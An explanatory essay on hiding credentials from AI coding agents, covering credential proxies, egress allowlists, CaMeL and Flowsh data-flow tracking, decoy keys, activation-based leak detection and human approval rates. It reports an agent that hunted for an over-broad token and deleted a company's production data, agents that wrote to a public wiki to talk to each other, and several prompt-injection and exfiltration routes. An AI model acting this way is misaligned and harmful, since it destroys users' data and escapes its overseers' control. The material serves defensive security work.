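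All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work. The vault was set to put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure isn't counted in the 16 probes. It does weaken the FRED experiment, because finding no key on other sites is stronger evidence when the vault is shown to add the key to requests to the right site, and only the GitHub experiment showed that.

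The researchers also didn't test the hardest attacks. They never asked an approved service to send the key back (the reflection problem described earlier), and they didn't test redirects. They didn't plant a prompt injection or try to misuse the GitHub connector, since every request to an outside service only read data. The experiments therefore support the claim that ordinary code can't find the key in this product, but they don't measure what hostile code can do with the key.

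The researchers also rated eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 5, for likelihood and impact:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |
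| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Key sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |

Kenney and colleagues describe these as their own judgments. No experiment supports the drop for prompt injection, and they name an injection benchmark as the most valuable next step. The drop for pasted secrets depends on people no longer pasting them once a vault exists. The top row is the most convincing because it follows from how a vault works. A token that can delete a repository can still delete it when the token is stored in a vault.

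### Limits on what the key can do

The most direct remedy for excess permissions is a key with fewer permissions. If the payment provider can issue a key that allows charges but not refunds, the calendar library's refund request fails however it reaches the provider. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. In practice, though, the trend is toward broader access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

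Many services can't issue a key limited to what the task needs, so the platform has to check each request, for example with the host, path and method rules described in the previous section. A rule about the type of action is often too coarse. In Podala Narasimha's example, an agent is allowed to change how many copies of a program are running. Setting that number to zero shuts the program down, so the rule has to cover the number as well as the command. For the clinic, a useful rule would allow one deposit per booking, at the clinic's usual price.

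He enforces some rules twice, at a gateway in front of the tools and again at the service that carries out the action. The gateway has more information about who made the request and why, while the service's rule still applies if hostile code gets around the gateway. But no rule can ensure that a permitted action is wise. For example, the calendar library could charge the correct deposit on every real booking a month early, and each request would pass.

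Checking a request's HTTP method gives less protection than it seems to. The command-line version of Codex has a "limited" network mode that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which aren't meant to change anything (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*). This would block a refund, but it would still allow a request for every past payment, and data could still leave inside a web address. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed only to read the web wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as a reason to treat every request as a possible leak.

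### Approval of costly actions

A platform can also require a person's approval before the agent does anything expensive or irreversible. Each approval should cover one exact request. Podala Narasimha uses approvals that expire and are tied to a hash of the tool and its inputs, so an agent can't get approval for a $20 refund and then send one for $2,000. OpenAI says Codex always asks for approval before it calls a connector's tool that is marked as destructive, but this safeguard relies on the connector's developer to mark it.

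People are poor at reviewing permission prompts when the prompts come often. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Hyrax, a website that covered a later Anthropic experiment, puts the figure at 97%. In that experiment, Anthropic replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what it was measuring. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and didn't get worse over time.

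The classifier did much better, but it missed about one dangerous command in nine, and an attacker can keep rewording a command until it passes. People should also review better when they are asked to approve less. In Anthropic's own use, running Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the sandbox contained. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they do seem to read when a decision looks important. Someone who approves every command an agent runs probably won't notice a strange one, but a clinic that approves two refunds a week has a good chance of noticing a strange refund.

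### Why an allowed host can still carry data out

The usual defense for data that has to be in the sandbox is egress control, which restricts outbound connections to a list of allowed hosts. It blocks the simplest theft, an upload to the attacker's own server, even if no one recognizes the attack. GitHub says its cloud agent starts behind a firewall with a recommended list. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a similar firewall for agents in build pipelines and limits its purpose to controlling which domains an agent can contact.

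A list of allowed hosts doesn't restrict whose account receives the data or what the request contains. An agent that builds JavaScript apps normally needs npm, but anyone with a free account can publish there. PromptArmor warns that a prompt injection could make an agent publish private data as a package the attacker can download. The earlier examples in which the attacker had an account at the payment provider or at Anthropic work the same way. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted routes.

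An agent may be able to reach hosts that the customer didn't put on the allowlist. GitHub's firewall always allows the hosts its agent uses to communicate with GitHub. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's limited mode may also allow some of the platform's own hosts.

A company can close some of these gaps by giving the sandbox a private copy of the package registry that only allows downloads, or by having the proxy require the company's own account, as header injection does. But a fixed list can't express the rule a company usually wants, which is that the agent may look things up on a site as long as it doesn't send patient data there. Enforcing that rule requires tracking what the agent has read.

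### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, does this for agents that call tools. It builds on an idea of Willison's from 2023, which is to split the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. Suppose the receptionist asks the agent to refund the deposit for whichever booking the latest email cancels. The planning model might write:

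```python
email = read_latest_email()
booking = reader_model("Which booking does this cancel?", email)
refund_deposit(booking)
```

The email may contain a hidden instruction to refund everyone. The planning model wrote the program before anything opened the email, so the instruction can't add more refunds. It could still trick the second model into returning the wrong booking. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which labels every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. The interpreter passes these labels to a policy before each tool call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). The clinic's policy could allow the refund only if the email came from the patient who made that booking. Another policy could block sending a patient's record to anyone outside the clinic.

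This is a better answer to the confused deputy than a host list, because the decision depends on where a request's contents came from. The tracking has gaps, though. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a leak that works roughly like this:

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

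If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to false, and the program skips `rich = False`. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when a line that changes it runs, so it still treats `rich` as public. The last line can then send the email, and the stranger learns only that the balance is high. A careless or hostile planning model could cause this leak, but a prompt injection would have trouble doing so because the planning model never reads the injected text. A different flaw, in the loop that retries failed programs, could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

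Garby and colleagues also report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of tasks it completes in a set of banking tests. They built a successor in their own small programming language, with computer-checked proofs that its labels follow data correctly. With its checks always on, the successor completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

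The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had three CaMeL agents summarize job applications and send the summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated it as data, but the second pasted the summary into its request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated that request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

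The fix was to give each agent separate channels for instructions and data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests with no data policies, so they measured whether an attacker could change the plan, not whether private data could leak through an unchanged plan.

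CaMeLoT adds an earlier check, before any tool runs. It maps every order in which the program's steps could run and tests that map against rules such as "confirm the host before isolating it". If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and tries again.

### From tool calls to shell commands

A coding agent fits this design badly. It usually has to read files and error messages before it can plan the next step. It also works through shell commands, and nobody can tell from the text of `npm test` which files the tests will open or which servers they will contact. Flowsh, from Kim and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere, watches what each command does instead:

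1. The command runs in a sandbox whose only exits are monitored files and a network proxy.
2. Each time it opens a file or contacts a site, Flowsh adds that source's label to the command's own label.
3. Before a request leaves, the proxy checks the label and blocks the request if it breaks the policy.
4. Changes to files wait in a separate layer until the command ends, and Flowsh then applies them or asks the user.

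Labels combine by intersection. If A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may receive anything made from both. In the version the researchers tested, Flowsh allows a request if everything the command has read is trusted, or if the destination may read all of it. The clinic's agent could open the calendar library's documentation, which is public but untrusted, and keep browsing. Once it also opened the patient table, Flowsh would block requests to the library's site.

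The tests assumed a worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes as soon as planted text reaches it. One set had 17 office and software tasks, such as planning a week or fixing a reported bug, and the other was Terminal-Bench, a standard set of 89 command-line tasks. Each task ran three times:

| | Office and software tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
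| No restrictions, no approvals | 94% | 78% |
| Flowsh with a perfect approver | 88% | 68% |
| Flowsh with no approver | 59% | 62% |

With no approver, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks that reached a model. With an approver, it needed roughly 1.2 approval questions per completed office or software task, compared with 6.7 for a system that needed approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. But this approver never makes a mistake, which is far from how Anthropic's testers behaved. Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether their more informative questions help real people decide.

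Tasks that mix untrusted text with private data are hard, such as using a stranger's documentation to fix a booking app that holds real patient records. Without an approver, Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs that mixed the two.

Flowsh has the same gap as host lists because it gives each site a single label. If the clinic marks its payment provider as allowed to receive patient data, Flowsh will also allow a request that sends the data to a stranger's account with that provider. The tests didn't cover this, since every attempt to steal data sent it to the attacker's own server. The default policy also lets private data leave if no untrusted text was involved, so it wouldn't catch a model that leaks by mistake. Customers can turn that exception off, but they will then be asked more questions.

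### Scanning, decoys and the model's internal activity

When prevention fails, a platform can try to detect the leak. The simplest method is to search outgoing text for strings that look like keys. Like the redaction filters described earlier, it misses a key that the code has encoded or split up.

Another method plants decoys, fake keys that no honest program needs. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for how well this works. If an agent can see m real keys and k decoys, and an attacker takes one at random, the chance of detection is

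k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the scanner misses a decoy that does leak. In their tests β was 1%. With two real keys and eight decoys, the platform would catch the thief about 79% of the time. If a vault hides both real keys, m is zero and the figure rises to 99%, so hiding secrets makes decoys more useful. But an attacker can recognize a decoy if the code shows which key it really uses. Decoys also reveal nothing about an attacker who copies patient records or uses the real key through the proxy.

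The third method looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Chauhan and Revankar recorded them just before the model wrote its first word and measured how far they differed from those for ordinary requests. They then trained a small classifier to recognize when the model was about to reveal a key. This works even if the model goes on to encode the key, because the measurement comes before the output. They published the work at a workshop in mid-2026, with these results for single-message attacks:

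| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning the output for decoys | 30% | 0% |
| Filtering the output | 55% | 8% |
| Activations | 88% | 1.5% |
| Their full system | 94% | 1.8% |
| Their full system without activations | 71% | 0.8% |

The full system also keeps a running score of how much each conversation may have revealed, to catch an attacker who extracts a key one character at a time. It caught 90% of 50 invented conversations of this kind, while searching for the key caught none. It tended to miss short conversations, and an attacker could reset the score by starting a new one.

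These results don't transfer easily to a coding platform. The classifier needs access to the model's activations, which companies that offer closed models don't give their customers, and the researchers tested it only on open models with up to eight billion parameters. They also left out secrets in tool calls, a gap they call a severe blind spot. A coding agent would normally leak a secret through a tool call, as Devin did in the tests described earlier when it sent secrets out through shell commands and its browser. The calendar library steals secrets after the model has finished, so the model's activations would show nothing unusual.

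### Why a good detector still produces mostly false alarms

Even a much better detector would struggle, because leaks are rare. Suppose a platform runs a million sessions, 10 of which leak a secret. Its detector catches 99% of leaks and raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of honest sessions:

- Real alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The security team gets about 1,010 alerts, of which about 10 are real. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours, and a thief could use the leaked keys long before the team finishes.

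At the rates of Chauhan and Revankar's full system, the same million sessions would produce about 18,000 alerts, and only one in 1,900 would be real. Decoys should raise fewer false alarms, because legitimate code would rarely send one anywhere. Chauhan and Revankar's test doesn't prove this, because it measured false alarms on 1,000 ordinary prompts, and a method that raises none in 1,000 could still raise them at a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million sessions.

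A platform can cope with many false alarms if its first response is automatic and causes little disruption, such as pausing the session. If the alert concerns a key in a vault, the platform could also replace the key without changing the app, because the placeholder stays the same. Patient records can't be replaced, so the detector has to stop a request containing them before it leaves.

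## What does hiding secrets cost, and when is it worth it?

Hiding a key makes ordinary failures harder to diagnose, because the agent can't look at the key to narrow down the cause. If the clinic's deposit test returns a login error, the key may have expired, the proxy may lack a rule for that address, or the model's code may be wrong.

### Tests that can't log in

During Codex's research preview, a developer described a problem in *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The developer's project needed packages from a second private repository. The access token worked when the developer tested the setup script, but in real tasks the variable meant to hold it was empty and the download failed. Writing the token into the script would have exposed it in the task logs. An OpenAI employee replied that Codex now passes secrets to the setup script in a file that it deletes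 when setup ends. The developer confirmed that this worked.

The company's repositories require signed commits, so the developer also had to download each of Codex's changes, sign it and push it again. The fix doesn't solve this problem, because signing happens after the agent has edited the code, and by then Codex has deleted the secrets. The setup script could save the signing key to disk, but then the agent could read it.

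Programs that need a live key while they run have the same difficulty, and here OpenAI intends the restriction. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, one user recommends having Codex run unit tests, which check small pieces of code without outside services, while the developer runs the tests that need real keys on their own computer. That user is happy with the arrangement but often merges Codex's changes before reviewing them. If a hosting service publishes the main branch automatically, unreviewed code could run with access to the live keys. The user who started the thread was disappointed that Codex couldn't run its own code and considered making separate keys to discard afterward. That seems a reasonable compromise if each key has a low spending limit.

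Cursor's cloud agents had the opposite problem, according to *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a feature request on Cursor's forum. The token for private packages was missing during setup but available to the agent afterward. This is worse for security because the agent gets a token that only the setup step needs.

Codex can also work in several copies of a repository at once, and a new copy may lack the `.env` file. The user post *Codex worktrees need a runtime preflight for missing .env files* describes this gap as unresolved and requests a check that lists missing files before the agent starts.

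A clear error would help with safety as well as convenience, because an agent that can't log in may look for another key. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 found a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and searched for a token that would let it. In an unrelated file, it found one that was created for managing web domains but allowed any operation.

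The volume held production data, and PocketOS's founder said deleting it took nine seconds. The company was without about three months of reservations and customer data until Railway restored them from a separate disaster backup. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Dodds sells a product that hides keys, but doesn't claim that hiding this one would have been enough, since the token's permissions were also far too broad.

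### Placeholders that look wrong, or too right

Some programs check a key's format before they send a request. If the clinic's payment library expects a particular prefix, it may reject a meaningless placeholder, and the request never reaches the proxy that would swap in the real key. Varlock's *Credential proxy* lets the customer choose a placeholder that resembles a real Stripe key. Aembit's *Client library patterns for Agent Proxy* says any string that passes the library's check will work.

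A convincing placeholder can also mislead a program if it has the wrong prefix. Varlock's example placeholder begins with `sk_test_`, the prefix of a Stripe test key. If the clinic used it in place of its live key, code that checks the prefix to detect test mode would treat live payments as tests. Staff might see a message that no real money was moving while the proxy charged real cards. The placeholder should therefore have the same prefix as the key it replaces.

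### Certificates, extra rules and delay

Every program in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. *Docker Sandboxes (sbx) vs Sandcat* (Warski, 2026) found that many developer tools, including Java and Node, ignore the operating system's list of trusted authorities. Both products he compared set an extra option for Java, but some programs compiled from Java code still needed separate treatment. Warski calls this "a bit of a pain" but doable.

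Each service also needs a rule, which in Docker tells the proxy which traffic to match, which header to write and what value to put there. The rule for a well-known service can take one line, but an unfamiliar service may need experiments. The FRED connector in Kenney and colleagues' test failed because the key was in the wrong place. Storing the key can also take several steps. Docker has separate secret stores for local sandboxes, cloud sandboxes started from the command line and its web platform, and it says none of them can use a key saved in another.

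A hosted platform can spread this work over many customers. For example, an app builder that writes and tests one rule for a payment provider can reuse it for every clinic and shop that takes deposits. A developer with one script and one unusual service has to do all the work alone.

Nobody appears to have published the delay that a credential proxy adds on a hosted coding platform. Cloudflare describes the delay from its own proxy as "extremely minimal" because the proxy runs on the same machine as the sandbox, but gives no figure. The closest measurement is for *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a prototype that makes requests on an agent's behalf. In 500 trials of each kind, it added 0.149 milliseconds to the median web request and 0.208 milliseconds to the median SSH command. The targets were on the local machine, and the paper doesn't describe decrypting web traffic, so a proxy that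 intercepts HTTPS could take longer.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of about six milliseconds for a more heavily protected relay that does decrypt requests, in this case to language models. That delay would add about 1% to a card charge that takes half a second, and six seconds in total for an agent that makes 1,000 requests in a row. Bad settings can cause much longer delays. Tetrate measured about two milliseconds for another gateway in front of language models, but its early runs showed delays of 3.5 to 6.2 seconds per request because Linux was limiting the gateway's processor time.

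### Many keys in one place

A proxy and its vault concentrate keys in one place, but leaving them spread across many machines can also be risky. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes an audit of AI agents in healthcare that found credentials in startup scripts, in `.env` files and in configuration files that any account on the machine could read. The fix was to put a proxy beside each agent's container to hold that agent's keys for Anthropic, GitHub, Google Cloud and the project-tracking service Linear. Breaking into the container is no longer enough to copy the keys, but an attacker who breaks into the proxy gets all of them.

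Jin and colleagues call their own broker a high-value target for this reason. The OpenCode breach and the store of 136 keys at Hugging Face show that attackers do reach such targets.

The proxy can also read each request it decrypts and change the replies. Xie and colleagues studied routers, relays that forward an agent's requests to several model providers. A malicious router can alter a command in the model's reply before the agent runs it. Their defense puts the part of the router that handles the text in an enclave, an area of the processor that even the machine's operating system can't read. The customer's software checks which program is in the enclave before it sends anything. This protects the conversation from the router's operator, who still holds the provider keys, so the design doesn't replace a vault.

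Simpler precautions also help. Infisical, which sells secret storage, advises running the proxy on a separate machine and accepting connections only from machines that run agents. Varlock's proxy runs on the agent's computer under the same user account. Varlock warns that a determined agent could start a process that the proxy doesn't monitor and fetch the secrets from their source, so the agent also needs a separate sandbox.

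The proxy doesn't have to store every long-lived key. *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* (Loganathan, 2026) describes a proxy that can ask the customer's own login service for a short-lived token and keep it only for a set time. If the login service fails, the proxy refuses the request. Refusing is safe, but the clinic could lose deposits during an outage even though its page and payment provider both work.

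### Does an agent have to see its credentials?

The day after Cursor's report, Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes online, wrote, "An agent that acts on your infrastructure has to see your credentials". It argued that every record of the session then contains them, and cited a fault in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. When a request to the model failed, Hermes saved a copy of the request, including the key in its header. A tool for exporting user profiles left out the obvious secret files but included these copies. Foma found seven such copies on its own machine, each with a working credential.

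The evidence about records is good, but Foma's claim about agents is too strong. In Kenney and colleagues' GitHub test, the code logged in without holding a key, and Anthropic's connectors let Claude post to Slack without seeing a token. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* now describes a counterexample in Hermes itself, a sandbox that holds only stand-in credentials, which work only through the proxy. If Hermes had been sending a stand-in when its requests failed, the saved copies would have contained nothing worth stealing. Foma's claim holds where no proxy can make the login or calculate the signature, which is why the clinic's database password is hard to hide.

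Another view is that the sandbox may hold a credential if it expires soon and grants few permissions. SecurityWeek quotes 1Password's chief technology officer, Nancy Wang, calling credentials issued at the moment of use "the only viable security model for AI-native development". Short lifetimes help most when someone finds a key long after the session, as in Cursor's old traces. The token that PocketOS's agent found was left over from other work, so with a short lifetime it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But if the agent had received a fresh token with the same broad permissions, even a one-minute lifetime would have left time for the nine-second deletion. Limiting the token to managing domains would have prevented the deletion in either case.

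As described earlier, Anthropic objects that limiting a token relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its system works out the permissions for each task when someone assigns it, and an agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes.

These arguments are compatible, because a capable agent may still find an unexpected use for a permission it does have. An agent couldn't use a token for managing domains to delete PocketOS's data, but it might use one to send the company's visitors to a different site. An ordinary token can't limit an agent to the intended uses of a permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission such as `email.send` doesn't specify who should receive the email or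 why.

Hiding a token from an agent doesn't remove the need to limit how the agent can use it. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a hidden GitHub token that the proxy will send anywhere on GitHub's API. An agent could use it to publish private code on a public page. Zhao's proxy therefore also checks each request's method and path, and searches the request for other secrets. In a test, it refused all ten attempts at misuse. Four went to other hosts, four used a forbidden path or method on GitHub, and two hid a different secret in a permitted request. The test was small, and Zhao wrote both the attacks and the defense. The search looks for known kinds of key, so it would miss patient records.

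*Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines the approaches. Secure hardware holds the keys, so the model's process never gets anything it could use to create tokens. A cloud agent's key lasts for one task, and a named person approves each high-risk action.

### The options compared

For a secret that generated code has to use, the choice is usually between these:

| | Raw key in the sandbox | Short-lived, narrow token in the sandbox | Key behind a proxy |
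|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Any code can copy it, and it works until someone cancels it | Any code can copy it, but it soon expires | Code can't copy it unless an approved service returns it |
| Misuse | Everything the key allows, from any computer | Only what the token allows, until it expires | Whatever the key and the proxy's rules both allow, while the code can reach the proxy |
| Debugging | Easiest, because programs log in normally | Nearly as easy, but the token may expire during a task | Hardest, because the key, the rule or the certificate may be at fault |
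| Setup effort | Paste one value | Set up a service that issues tokens, and choose permissions for each task | Write a rule for each service and make programs trust the certificate |
| Recovery after a leak | Cancel the key and replace it everywhere | Revoke the token or wait, then issue another | Usually only the stand-in needs replacing, but a breach of the vault means replacing every key |

The theft row has some experimental support. When Jin and colleagues told agents to reveal an API key, agents that held the key leaked it in every trial, while agents that used the broker never did. The same tests neither support nor contradict the misuse row, because no agent managed a forbidden action, even when it held the raw key.

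A raw key is good enough when a leak would do almost no harm, as with a test key or a throwaway key with a small spending limit. Short-lived tokens suit services that already issue them and programs that a proxy can't handle. A proxy is worth setting up for a key that can move money or will stay valid for months, especially if a platform can reuse the same proxy rule for other customers. Combining a proxy with short-lived tokens, as Loganathan's proxy does, gives the best protection but takes the most work.

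People sometimes need more access than agents do. Loganathan accepts that a developer may need the real key to debug a new integration. The developer can debug it outside the sandbox and then describe the fault to the agent. An agent can also learn a lot from the proxy's log, if the log shows which rule matched and whether the proxy added the key.

### The clinic's decision

**The payment key.** The agent should get a test key as an ordinary environment variable, so it can run and debug the whole deposit page without a proxy. The live key should be in a small payment service that the agent can't edit, like the one behind the `charge_deposit` tool described earlier. The calendar library then can't issue refunds or read past payments. If the app builder doesn't offer such a service, the next best choice is a placeholder with a rule that allows only new deposits, along with a key that can't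 issue refunds if the payment provider offers one. Staff can make the occasional refund on the payment provider's site.

During development, the agent should use a separate database of invented patients, because the password to that database can safely be in the sandbox. The live app's database password is harder to hide, because many proxies handle only web requests. Aembit says its proxy can log in to databases, and the clinic should use something similar if its platform provides it.

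The clinic shouldn't wait for that, because hiding this password protects less than hiding the payment key does. The booking page has to read the valuable patient data, so hostile code in the page can read it too, even if the password is hidden. The live app can have a real password for a database account that can read and change appointments but can't open other medical records or delete tables. The database should accept that account only from the app's own servers, so that a stolen password won't work from another computer. If the platform can issue a new password every few hours, an old copy in a log soon becomes useless. The clinic also needs a backup that no password in the app can delete.

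The **deploy token** shouldn't be in the sandbox, and code there shouldn't be able to use it through a proxy either, because that code could then replace the booking page without ever seeing the token. The agent only needs to push to its own branch, which a relay like Anthropic's can allow. After the receptionist approves a version, the separate deploy job described earlier should publish it with its own short-lived token. That job runs no code from the project, so it can hold the real token without a proxy.
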